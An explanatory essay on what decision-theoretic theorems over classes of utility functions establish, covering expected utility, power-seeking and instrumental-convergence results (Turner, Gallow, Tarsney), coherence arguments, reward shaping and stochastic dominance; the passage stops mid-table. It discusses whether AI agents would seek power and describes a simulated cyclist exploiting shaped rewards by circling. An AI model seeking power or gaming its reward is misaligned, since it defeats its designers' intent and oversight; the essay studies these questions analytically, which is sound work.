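# What theorems about every utility function in a class prove, and what they imply about agents' goals

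## What do theorems about one, every or most utility functions say?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Some of its theorems identify what a particular agent should do in a particular choice, given what it wants and how likely each consequence is. Others don't specify what the agent wants. They hold, for instance, for every agent who prefers more money to less, or for most of the ways an agent could rank a set of prizes. These theorems are appealing partly because they seem to apply to agents whose wants nobody knows. How far they do apply depends on exactly what each theorem generalises over, which is easy to get wrong.

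### Acts, outcomes and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic notions with the example of a person choosing between two acts, taking an umbrella on a long walk or leaving it at home. The three possible outcomes are staying dry without the umbrella, staying dry but carrying it, and getting wet. The chance of rain is 0.6. Each act corresponds to a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. Leaving the umbrella is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella leads to the middling outcome for certain, which also counts as a lottery.

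The available acts and the probabilities of their outcomes make up the *decision problem*. It contains nothing about what the walker wants. That information belongs to the *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × u(o)

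Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent performs act A, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Expected utility theory recommends the act for which this number is highest. (Decision theorists disagree about how to understand P_A when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Carrying an umbrella is no evidence about the weather, so the rival readings agree about the walker.)

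Two walkers with different utility functions can face this same problem:

| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of dry, nothing to carry | 10 | 8 |
| Utility of dry, carrying umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order, yet the first should take the umbrella and the second should leave it. So a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine a choice between lotteries, and the sizes of the numbers must matter too.

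The utility numbers get their meaning from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) sets out step by step. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The middling outcome has utility 1/2 for the first walker and 1/3 for the second. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, which is too low for the first walker to leave it but high enough for the second.

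The theorem covers any agent whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. If it ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to it as the middle one. And mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, does not change its choices.

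Utility need not be selfish or tied to pleasure. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinner has a utility function, and so would an agent that cared only about the number of paperclips in the world. The class of all utility functions is therefore very large, but it doesn't cover every conceivable agent, because not all of them maximise expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats expected utility maximisation as a substantive assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, but stresses that it doesn't limit what those goals are.

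### Two things to generalise over, and the order in which to do it

The walker's best act depends on both the walker's utilities and the decision problem, and a theorem can generalise over either. The table shows that the best act can change when the utilities change and the decision problem stays the same. It can also change when the utilities stay the same: for the first walker, leaving the umbrella becomes the better act once the chance of rain drops below one half. A theorem that covers every utility function may cover only one decision problem, and a theorem that covers every decision problem of some kind may cover only one utility function.

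Much of the work on unknown goals holds the decision problem fixed and varies what the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and remove the rewards. This leaves a decision problem in the sense above, and they ask which policies would be optimal in it under different reward functions. The philosopher Gallow takes a similar approach in *Instrumental Divergence*, on the grounds that there is a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's possible desires, but no natural way to list all the decisions an agent might face or to assign them probabilities. Tarsney objects that earlier theorems on whether agents will seek power are narrow in both the goals and the environments they cover. They typically assume that the agent's goal is to maximize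 a discounted sum of rewards over time, and they also assume a good deal about its surroundings. One theorem, for example, divides the environment into separate regions with fixed rules for how resources in each region grow.

When a claim generalises, the order of "for every" and "there is" matters a great deal. Compare:

- For every utility function, there is an act that is best.
- There is an act that is best under every utility function.

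The upper claim is trivially true when the number of acts is finite, since at least one act must have the highest expected utility. The lower claim is far stronger, and the two walkers show that it fails for the umbrella. The lower claim implies the upper, because an act that is best under every utility function is best under each one, but inferring the lower claim from the upper is a fallacy.

Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. This does not imply that any act could be somebody's favourite, though the mistake is more tempting here. Suppose an agent can choose any one of three prizes, or press a button that delivers one of the three at random. For each prize, some desires make the button better than that prize. But no desires make the button better than all three,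 because its expected utility is an average of the prizes' utilities and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

The example depends on describing the outcomes only as prizes. An agent who enjoyed surprises might well prefer the button, but then "getting the prize by surprise" and "getting the prize by asking for it" would be different outcomes. Gallow, adapting a term of the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a decision a *grand-world decision* if the descriptions of its outcomes include which act the agent chose, and a *small-world decision* otherwise. In a grand-world decision, every act is uniquely best under infinitely many desires. Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions, so it is worth checking how much detail the outcomes contain before accepting a claim about "all possible goals".

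### Three prizes

A slightly richer problem shows how the theorems differ. An agent can take prize *a* now, which ends the problem, or wait and then choose between prizes *b* and *c*. This simplifies Gallow's "Take or Wait?" problem, in which a new prize arrives each day. One can draw it as a *decision tree*, a diagram of successive choices and chance events that end in outcomes. A *contingency plan* specifies what to do at every choice point the agent might reach, and here the agent has three to pick from: take *a*; wait and choose *b*; wait and choose *c*. Each prize lies at the end of exactly one path, so one can tell from the prize which choices the agent made. The utilities of *b* and *c* already include any dislike the agent has of waiting.

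Suppose the utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 0.6 and 0. If the agent waits, it will then choose *b*, so waiting is worth 0.6. Taking *a* is worth 1, so the agent takes *a*.

If we exchange the values of *a* and *b*, taking *a* is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 1, so the agent waits. Neither first move is therefore best under every utility function. In general, the agent should take *a* when *a*'s utility is higher than the larger of the other two utilities, and wait when it is lower.

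An exchange of this kind is a *permutation*, a reassignment of the same utility values to different outcomes. All the utility functions that permutations can produce from a given one form its *orbit*. The orbit of the original function has six members, because there are six ways to distribute three different values over three prizes:

| Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* | Worth of waiting | Best first move |
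|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | take *a* |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | take *a* |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | wait |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | wait |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | wait |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | wait |

Waiting is best in four cases out of six. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the same count for the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him; if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. When the values 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these three outcomes, staying alive is best in four of the six assignments. The paper's explanation also applies to the prizes. Each assignment that favours taking *a*, by giving it the top value, has two counterparts that favour waiting, one made by swapping *a*'s value with *b*'s and the other by swapping it with *c*'s. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

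It would be natural to conclude that waiting does well because two prizes lie behind it and only one lies in front. That is not quite right. Suppose that an agent who waits does not get to choose, and a fair coin decides between *b* and *c*. Waiting is then worth the average of their utilities: 0.3 when *a* has the value 1, 0.5 when *a* has the value 0.6, and 0.8 when *a* has the value 0. Now taking *a* is best in four cases out of six. The prizes and the orbit are the same as before, and a change in the decision problem has reversed the majority. (The middle value matters here as well. Had it been 0.4, waiting would have kept its four.)

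### What each kind of result can do

A *scenario result* is proven for one specified decision problem. One example is the finding that an agent with utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 takes *a*, which specifies the utilities too. A *universal theorem* holds for every utility function in a stated class. In the three-prize problem, no first move is best under every possible utility function, but there is a universal theorem for a smaller class. Waiting is best under every utility function that puts *a* last. A *majority theorem*, such as the four-in-six count, holds for most utility functions in a class, in a stated sense of "most". The labels can overlap, since "scenario" concerns the decision problem and "universal" concerns the utilities. The theorem about agents who put *a* last is therefore both a universal theorem and a scenario result.

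A scenario result can show that something is possible, and it can refute a universal claim. For example, a single agent who is right to take *a* refutes the claim that waiting is always at least as good. But a scenario result is almost no evidence against a claim about most agents. Gallow gives several cases in which an agent has no reason to preserve itself or gather resources. In one, the agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding would only delay it. Gallow grants that such cases don't count against *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. That claim is about what is likely, so it can be true despite any number of unusual exceptions.

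A universal theorem lets us draw a conclusion about an agent without knowing which utility function in the class it has. If an agent puts *a* last, it should wait, whether it prefers *b* or *c* and however strongly. But we must know that the agent's utility function belongs to the class, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that it really faces the problem in the theorem. If an observer mistakes the coin toss for a free choice, a theorem about free choices does not apply, however many utility functions it covers.

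Majority theorems are the easiest to over-interpret, because a count such as "four in six" can be mistaken for a probability of two thirds. Turning the count into a probability requires a measure, which assigns weights to the utility functions, and reading it as two thirds assumes equal weights. Turner and colleagues note that their own use of "most" treats all members of an orbit alike, although some may be more likely in practice than others. Suppose an observer has good evidence that the agent's makers wanted it to value *a*, and gives a combined probability of 0.9 to the two assignments that put *a* first. That observer should expect the agent to wait with a probability of only 0.1, and the theorem still holds.

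Gallow and Tarsney both ask what an agent can be expected to do when its goals are unknown. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing, and Tarsney represents the same ignorance by a utility function drawn at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, warns that writers often conflate the claim that something would help to achieve many goals with the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. In the example with three prizes, suppose someone watches a stranger standing in front of prize *a* and knows the decision tree but not the stranger's tastes. The observer can work out that waiting is best in four of the six assignments, but the count alone does not establish whether this is any reason to expect the stranger to wait.

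## When does a result for one utility function extend to others?

Suppose that act A has a higher expected utility than act B for one agent. We then say that the agent's utility function *favours* A over B. If we put no limits on what an agent may want, there is always another utility function that does not favour A over B, and the proof is short.

### Why no preference extends to every utility function

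The result that infinitely many desires favour each of two acts with different expected consequences is Gallow's Proposition 1. To prove it, note that if A and B correspond to different lotteries, there must be some set of outcomes X that is more probable under A than under B. Give every outcome in X the utility x and every other outcome a lower utility y. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = (x − y) × (P_A(X) − P_B(X))

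Both factors are positive, so A has the higher expected utility. Infinitely many pairs of numbers have x above y, so infinitely many utility functions rank A above B. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that infinitely many others rank B above A. In the umbrella example, a walker who assigns a utility of 1 to getting wet and 0 to everything else should leave the umbrella at home. This preference is odd, but expected utility theory doesn't rule it out.

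The proof constructs infinitely many utility functions for A, but they all describe the same preferences in different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. If there are at least three outcomes, there are also infinitely many distinct preferences on each side, but proving this requires the margin rule derived below.

Proposition 1 compares two acts at a time. Gallow's Proposition 2 is a stronger result for grand-world decisions, in which every act is uniquely best under some utility function. A decision is grand-world exactly when no outcome that might follow one act might also follow another. The umbrella problem meets this condition, because only a walker who left the umbrella can get wet or stay dry with nothing to carry. For any act A, the proof gives utility x to every outcome in which the agent chooses A and a lower utility y to all other outcomes. The expected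 utility of A is then x, and that of every other act is y.

This construction needs outcomes that only A can bring about, and a small-world decision may not contain any. Gallow's case *Certain and Uncertain Acts* generalises the three prizes and the random button. For each way the world might turn out, the agent has an act that is certain to bring it about, and it has one uncertain act that might bring about any of them. Like the button, the uncertain act is never better than the best certain act, and it ties with that act only if the agent values all the worlds equally.

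With finitely many acts, an act can be somebody's sole favourite if and only if its lottery is not a mixture of the other acts' lotteries. If it is a mixture, the act can at best tie for first, as the button does. Otherwise, a flat surface separates its lottery from all mixtures of the others, so some utility function ranks the act above all the others. In a grand-world decision, no act's lottery can be a mixture of the others because the acts have no possible outcomes in common.

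Gallow notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence, including the one by Turner and colleagues, assume small-world decisions, which he thinks leaves out something relevant. For example, an agent whose strongest desire is to calculate the digits of π might decide against repurposing humanity's atoms simply because it prefers not to take time away from its calculations. A small-world description can leave that preference out of the analysis.

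Similar constructions appear in work on *Markov decision processes*, the models of states and rewards that Turner and colleagues use. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward, where rewards count for less the later they arrive. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its optimal behaviour. It characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These always include any function that gives the same reward in every state, because it makes every policy equally good.

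More observation can't rule out that an agent is indifferent. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an indifferent agent may do anything, including exactly what we saw it do, in as many environments as we try. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward function "trivial" if all policies score equally under it, and notes that the zero function is only one example. No act can therefore be strictly best under every utility function in the unrestricted class, since an indifferent agent's function is a counterexample. An act can still be at least as good as the others under every function in that class, but by Proposition 1 only if all the acts correspond to the same lottery.

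The AI researcher Rohin Shah applied the same kind of reasoning to behaviour as a whole. "Coherence arguments" aim to show that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will follow some strategy that is needlessly bad by its own standards, and people have used them to argue that highly capable AI systems will pursue goals. Shah replies in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each step at which the agent does what the policy prescribes, given the full record of states and actions so far, and 0 to every other step. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could get more.

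Shah's construction is close to the one in Gallow's Proposition 2, since the outcomes include the agent's actions and the utilities attach directly to those actions. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* grants that even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function, but replies that this leaves open which kinds of behaviour are probable. Shah's construction doesn't address that question because it concerns only what is possible.

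Shah's result depends on letting the utilities attach to any step of the history. *A simple toy coherence theorem* instead lets the agent value only the final state. Suppose an agent chooses X over Y at one fork and Y over X at another. If only the final state matters, both choices are optimal only if the agent values X and Y equally. If rewards along the way are also allowed, one can rationalise any policy by making each step's reward for following it large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. So a fairly mild restriction on the class is enough to turn a claim that fits any behaviour into one that some behaviour would contradict.

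### Changes that keep a preference

We can start with one utility function that favours A and ask how much we can change it before it stops favouring A, instead of starting with all utility functions and narrowing the class.

The safest move is a change of units, which, as we already know, leaves an agent's choices alone. To see why, let v = αu + c, where α is positive. Then

EU_v(A) − EU_v(B) = α × (EU_u(A) − EU_u(B))

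The constant c adds the same amount to both expected utilities, so it cancels out of their difference. The difference keeps its sign, so u and v rank acts the same way in every decision problem. Mathematicians call such a change a *positive affine transformation*.

Amin and Singh prove a similar result for reward functions that give a fixed reward for arriving in each state. They also prove the converse, that if two such functions have the same optimal policies in every environment, one is a positive affine transformation of the other. We can check whether two functions are related this way by subtracting each function's lowest reward from all its rewards, dividing by the gap between its highest and lowest, and comparing the results. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and any function that becomes the same four numbers has the same optimal policies in every environment.

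(One has to be careful about what the constant is added to. Amin and Singh's agent goes on collecting rewards forever, so an extra point per step is worth the same under every policy. If an agent could end the process early, the extra point would give it a reason to carry on, and its best policy might change.)

If we only need utility functions to agree about A and B in a given decision problem, the result extends much further. Suppose A's expected utility exceeds B's by d, and we change the utility of each outcome by less than d/2, up or down. An act's expected utility is an average over its outcomes, so it also changes by less than d/2. Even if A's expected utility falls and B's rises, the gap shrinks by less than d, so A's remains higher.

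The first walker's expected utilities were 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, a margin d of 1, so every utility can change by less than 0.5 and taking it will still be better. The least favourable change of 0.5 raises the utility of staying dry with nothing to carry from 10 to 10.5, raises getting wet from 0 to 0.5 and lowers carrying the umbrella from 5 to 4.5. Both acts then have an expected utility of exactly 4.5, so the limit of d/2 can't be raised for this walker.

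When the two acts share some outcomes the rule is too cautious, because changing the utility of a shared outcome affects both of them. If no utility changes by more than ε, the difference between the acts changes by at most

ε × Σ |P_A(o) − P_B(o)|

The sum is 2 when the acts have no outcomes in common, as in every grand-world decision, which gives the d/2 rule again. If A and B differ only in that A moves a probability of 0.01 from one outcome to another, the sum is 0.02, and A remains at least as good as B when utilities change by up to 50 times d. This is less impressive than it sounds, because d will usually be small for acts so similar.

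Doubling all the utilities doubles d, so its size is meaningful only relative to something like the distance between the best and worst outcomes, which is 10 for the first walker. On the same scale, the second walker's utilities are 10, about 3.3 and 0. The two walkers' utilities for carrying the umbrella differ by about 1.7, well outside the margin of 0.5, so it is not surprising that they choose differently.

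The margin rule also lets us construct the genuinely different preferences that Gallow's proof of Proposition 1 left out. His construction uses only two utility values, so if there are three or more outcomes, at least two of them must have the same utility. If we raise one of those utilities slightly, the agent prefers one of two outcomes it was previously indifferent between, so its preferences have changed, but it still favours A if the increase is small enough. Infinitely many increases are small enough.

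We can also combine utility functions that are far apart. Suppose that u and v both favour A over B, and let s and t be any positive weights. The utility function w = su + tv gives

EU_w(A) − EU_w(B) = s × (EU_u(A) − EU_u(B)) + t × (EU_v(A) − EU_v(B))

Both terms on the right are positive, so A also has the higher expected utility under w. This works because expected utility is linear in the utilities. Adding two utility functions adds the expected utilities they give each act, and scaling a function scales its expected utilities by the same factor.

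For example, a trustee choosing between two investments for two beneficiaries may want to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If both beneficiaries favour the same investment and agree about the probabilities, the trustee can choose it without deciding whose interests count for more. If they favour different investments, the weights can matter. They must agree about the probabilities because the rule combines different utilities within one decision problem, and people with different beliefs face different problems in the sense used here.

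The averaging rule helps prove theorems about large classes. If every function in a class is a positively weighted sum of a few simple ones, it is enough to show that the simple ones favour A. The rule applies to every weighted average of two functions that favour A, however different the two are, whereas the margin rule covers only functions close to a single one.

The averaging rule works for whole policies too. Amin and Singh restate Ng and Russell's theorem that, in effect, a policy is optimal if and only if the agent could not gain in any state by departing from it for one step and then returning to it. This gives a set of linear inequalities in the rewards. If two reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, any positively weighted sum of them does too, so a policy that is optimal under both is also optimal under the sum.

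### Agreement about a first move

It is tempting to apply the averaging rule to the opening move of a longer plan, and here it can fail. Take the three-prize problem again, in which an agent either takes *a* now or waits and then chooses between *b* and *c*. Here are two of its utility functions and their average:

| | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* | Worth of waiting | Best first move |
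|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes *b* most | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | wait |
| Likes *c* most | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | wait |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | take *a* |

Both of the original functions favour waiting by a wide margin, but their average favours taking *a*.

The averaging rule is valid, but it applies to acts whose lotteries stay fixed when the utilities change. Waiting has no fixed lottery, because the agent who likes *b* waits in order to choose *b* and the agent who likes *c* waits in order to choose *c*. If we compare whole plans instead of first moves, the two agents no longer agree. "Wait and choose *b*" is worth 1 to one agent and 0 to the other, and "wait and choose *c*" is worth the reverse. Each plan therefore averages 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 that taking *a* is worth to both agents.

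The average is like the utility function of a friend who has to choose for someone else and thinks that person is equally likely to like *b* or *c*. If the friend must choose without finding out which, *b* and *c* are each worth 0.5 in expectation, so *a* is the better choice. Waiting was worth 1 to the original agents because each of them knew which prize to pick at the end.

This failure occurs here only with functions that favour waiting. If two utility functions both favour taking *a*, each ranks *a* above both *b* and *c*. By the averaging rule, their average does too, so it also favours taking *a*. But a function favours waiting if it ranks either *b* or *c* above *a*. Averaging a function that ranks *b* above *a* with one that ranks *c* above *a* can produce a function that ranks neither above *a*.

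If two agents agree about a first move and would also make the same later choices, the average of their utility functions favours that move too, because the agents agree about a complete plan. The same is true if no choices remain after the first move. In the version where a coin decides between *b* and *c*, for example, waiting gives a fixed lottery worth 0.5 under both functions in the table, so both favour taking *a*, and so does their average.

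The margin rule is less fragile. The value of waiting is the larger of the utilities of *b* and *c*, and if neither utility changes by more than ε, neither can the larger of them. The same reasoning applies at every later choice and chance event, so the rule holds for first moves in decision trees of any finite length. In the table, waiting beats taking *a* by 0.4 under each original function, so waiting would still be better if each utility changed by less than 0.2. The average differs from each original function by 0.5 on both *b* and *c*, which is well beyond what the rule covers.

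### Changing the rewards without changing the best policy

The changes so far have been to the utilities of final outcomes. In a Markov decision process, the designer specifies rewards for single steps and can change them a great deal without changing what the agent should do.

A learning system that gets a reward only when it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to get there, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as *reward shaping*. These extra rewards can teach the system the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

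Klassen's slides show the problem in a small example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 by returning to where it started. It can repeat this indefinitely and soon earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

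Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the bonuses that avoid this. Assign a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state s. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, add to its reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent gains reward by entering a state with a high potential and loses reward by leaving it. In the cycling example, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step back then subtracts an extra 3, so going back and forth loses 2, just as it did without the bonuses.

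To see why this works in general, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up its discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The amount added on entering each state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. With finitely many states, the term left at the end shrinks to zero, so the whole sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal, and a slightly worse policy is still worse by the same amount as before. The argument doesn't depend on the probabilities of moving between states, so it holds in every environment with those states.

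This is effectively the change-of-units rule. Shaping can make the rewards for single steps look completely different, but it changes the utility of every complete history from a given starting state by the same constant. Shaping also explains how a reward function can be trivial without being constant. Adding a potential-based bonus to a reward function that is zero everywhere can make the reward vary from step to step, but all policies still score equally.

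This is consistent with Amin and Singh's result that only changes of units preserve the optimal policies in every environment, because their rewards depend only on the state in which the agent arrives. A shaping bonus usually also depends on the state the agent leaves. Removing that dependence requires giving every state the same potential. The bonus is then a constant, and adding a constant to the reward is just a change of units.

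If the process can end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. Otherwise the final state's potential would not cancel out of the sum of bonuses, and the agent might have reason to finish in a particular state just to collect it.

The optimal policy is the same whether or not the potential is well chosen. Klassen describes an experiment in which an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of the reward still to come. An accurate estimate makes learning easier, while a poor one may slow it down.

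Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. If a bonus F is not potential-based, then for some environment and some original reward function, adding F makes the wrong policies optimal. To see why, suppose the total bonus from each state were the same whatever the agent did and whatever the environment. Then minus that total would be a potential for F. So if F has no potential, in some environment two policies collect different total bonuses from the same state. Let the original reward be −F plus a small extra reward for following the policy with the larger total bonus. Under this original reward, that policy is worse than the other, because its total from −F is lower and the extra reward is too small to make up the difference. Adding F cancels −F and leaves only the extra reward, so the worse policy becomes the best one.

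The order of "for every" and "there is" matters here too. The converse concerns a single bonus that has to keep the same policies optimal for every original reward function. If we already know the reward function R, we can use R itself as the bonus. This doubles every reward and keeps the same policies optimal in every environment, even though R is usually not potential-based. But if the original reward is −R/2, adding R gives R/2, which reverses the agent's preferences.

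Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended both halves of the theorem to games with several agents, whose interests may partly conflict. Their version replaces a single agent's optimal policies with equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

If the environment is known and will not change, the designer can alter the rewards in more ways without affecting which actions are best. Skalse and colleagues describe changes that preserve the expected reward for each action in each state, given the environment's probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Raising the reward for arriving in one of them by 1 and lowering it for the other by 1 makes no difference on average. But if the agent moves to an environment where the state with the raised reward occurs nine times in ten, the change adds 0.8 to the action's expected reward, which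 may be enough to make it the best choice. They also allow any change to the reward for a step that cannot happen, which can matter only if the agent moves to an environment where that step is possible.

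## What holds for everyone who prefers more to less, or who dislikes risk?

If an agent might want anything at all, we cannot tell which of two different lotteries it should choose. But if the outcomes are amounts of money and we know the agent prefers more to less, we can tell for some pairs of lotteries, even without knowing how much it values each extra dollar. Economists call the theory of such cases *stochastic dominance*. Levy's survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* (1992) traces its use back to 1932, though most of the development came after a handful of papers in 1969 and 1970.

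Amounts below are in dollars. A utility function is *increasing* if a larger amount never has lower utility, so it may be flat in places.

### More is better

One lottery *first-order stochastically dominates* another if, for every amount x, the first is at least as likely as the second to yield x or more. Wolitzky gives this definition to students at MIT in *Comparing Risky Prospects*. For example, an even chance of 5 or 10 dominates an even chance of 0 or 10. The first lottery is certain to yield at least 5, while the second does so only half the time, and both have a one-half chance of yielding 10.

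Every agent with an increasing utility function finds the dominant lottery at least as good. The proof starts with an agent who cares only about having at least some amount t. Its utility function is a step function, equal to 0 below t and 1 from t upwards, so the expected utility of a lottery is the probability of getting at least t. First-order dominance therefore means that the dominant lottery is at least as good under every step function.

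These agents are rather odd, but every other increasing utility function is a sum of steps. Suppose an agent gives 0, 5 and 10 dollars the utilities 0, 7 and 10. We can build this function by adding 7 times the step at 5 to 3 times the step at 10. In general, if the possible amounts are x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ, then

u(x) = u(x₀) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × (step at xᵢ)

The weights in square brackets are never negative, because u is increasing. So, by the averaging rule, a lottery at least as good under every step is at least as good under u. In the example, the dominant lottery is better by 7 × (1 − 1/2) + 3 × (1/2 − 1/2) = 3.5. With infinitely many possible amounts, an integral replaces the sum.

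The steps also show that the test is no stricter than it needs to be. They are increasing functions themselves, so if a lottery fails the test at some t, the agent who only wants t disagrees with the ranking. (If we insist that more money must always be strictly better, we can tilt the step very slightly upwards, and by the margin rule this agent still disagrees.)

Dominance ranks the lotteries before any coin is tossed, so an agent who chooses the better one can still end up with less money. If separate coins decide the two lotteries, there is a one-in-four chance that the better one yields 5 and the worse one 10.

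### Disliking risk

Neither a sure 5 nor an even chance of 0 or 10 dominates the other. An agent who only cares about having at least 5 should take the sure amount, while one who only cares about having at least 10 should gamble. To rank the two options for a whole class of agents, we need to know more about their preferences.

A utility function is *concave* if each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. An agent with such a function is *risk-averse*, meaning it never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average amount for certain. *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes, defines *second-order stochastic dominance* as one lottery being at least as good as another under every increasing concave utility function. For proofs of the dominance rules, economists usually cite Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969), Hanoch and Levy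 (1969), and Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Increasing Risk* (1970).

Here the functions min(x, t), the smaller of x and t, replace step functions as the test, because step functions are not concave. An agent with this utility function values every dollar up to t equally and places no value on dollars beyond t.

We can build every increasing concave function out of these. Take the utilities 0, 7 and 10 for 0, 5 and 10 dollars again. Each dollar is worth 1.4 up to 5, and 0.6 from there to 10. The function is therefore

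u(x) = 0.8 × min(x, 5) + 0.6 × min(x, 10)

Both terms rise until x reaches 5, adding 1.4 per dollar, and after that only the second one does. The weight 0.8 is the drop in the value of a dollar at 5, and the weight 0.6 is the final value of a dollar. The same method works for any number of amounts. The drops are never negative because the function is concave, and the final value is never negative because the function is increasing. So, by the averaging rule, a lottery that passes the test at every t is at least as good for every agent in the class. If it fails at some t, the agent in the class with the utility function min(x, t) disagrees.

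In the test of the sure 5 against the gamble, the sure amount is worth t and the gamble is worth t/2 when t is at most 5. When t is between 5 and 10, the sure amount is worth 5 and the gamble is worth t/2, which is at most 5. When t is above 10, both are worth 5. Every risk-averse agent therefore finds the sure 5 at least as good.

The class of increasing concave utility functions does not rank a sure $4 against the gamble, because two functions in the class order them differently. At t = 4, the sure amount is worth 4 and the gamble is worth 2, so an agent who needs only $4 should take the sure amount. At t = 10, the sure amount is still worth 4 but the gamble is worth 5, so an agent who values all ten dollars equally should gamble.

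Suppose lotteries A and B have the same average. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that three ways of defining A as riskier than B are equivalent: every agent with a concave utility function finds B at least as good as A; A can be produced from B by adding noise that averages zero whatever B yields; and A can be reached from B, at least approximately, by repeatedly moving probability from the middle to the tails without changing the average. For instance, an even gamble on 0 or 10 is a sure 5 plus noise of 5 up or down. Their proof compares the lotteries' average shortfalls below each t, which is equivalent to comparing their averages of min(x, t), because min(x, t) is t minus the shortfall. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, found an error in how the original proof moves the probability and corrected it without changing the conclusions. Abe (2024), in *On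 Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gave a simpler construction.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can be a misleading measure of risk. Suppose one lottery yields 3 or 7 with equal chance, and another yields 4 nine times in ten and 14 otherwise. Both average 5, and their variances are 4 and 9. An agent that has no use for more than 4 gets an average of 3.5 that it can use from the first lottery and 4 from the second, so it should choose the second despite its higher variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that variance correctly ranks lotteries with equal averages only for agents with quadratic utility functions.

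### What a narrower class buys

The three comparisons come out differently depending on what we assume about the agent:

| | Any utility function | Increasing | Increasing and concave | Every dollar worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 5 or 10, against even chance of 0 or 10 | unranked | 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 |
| Sure 5, against even chance of 0 or 10 | unranked | unranked | sure 5 | tie |
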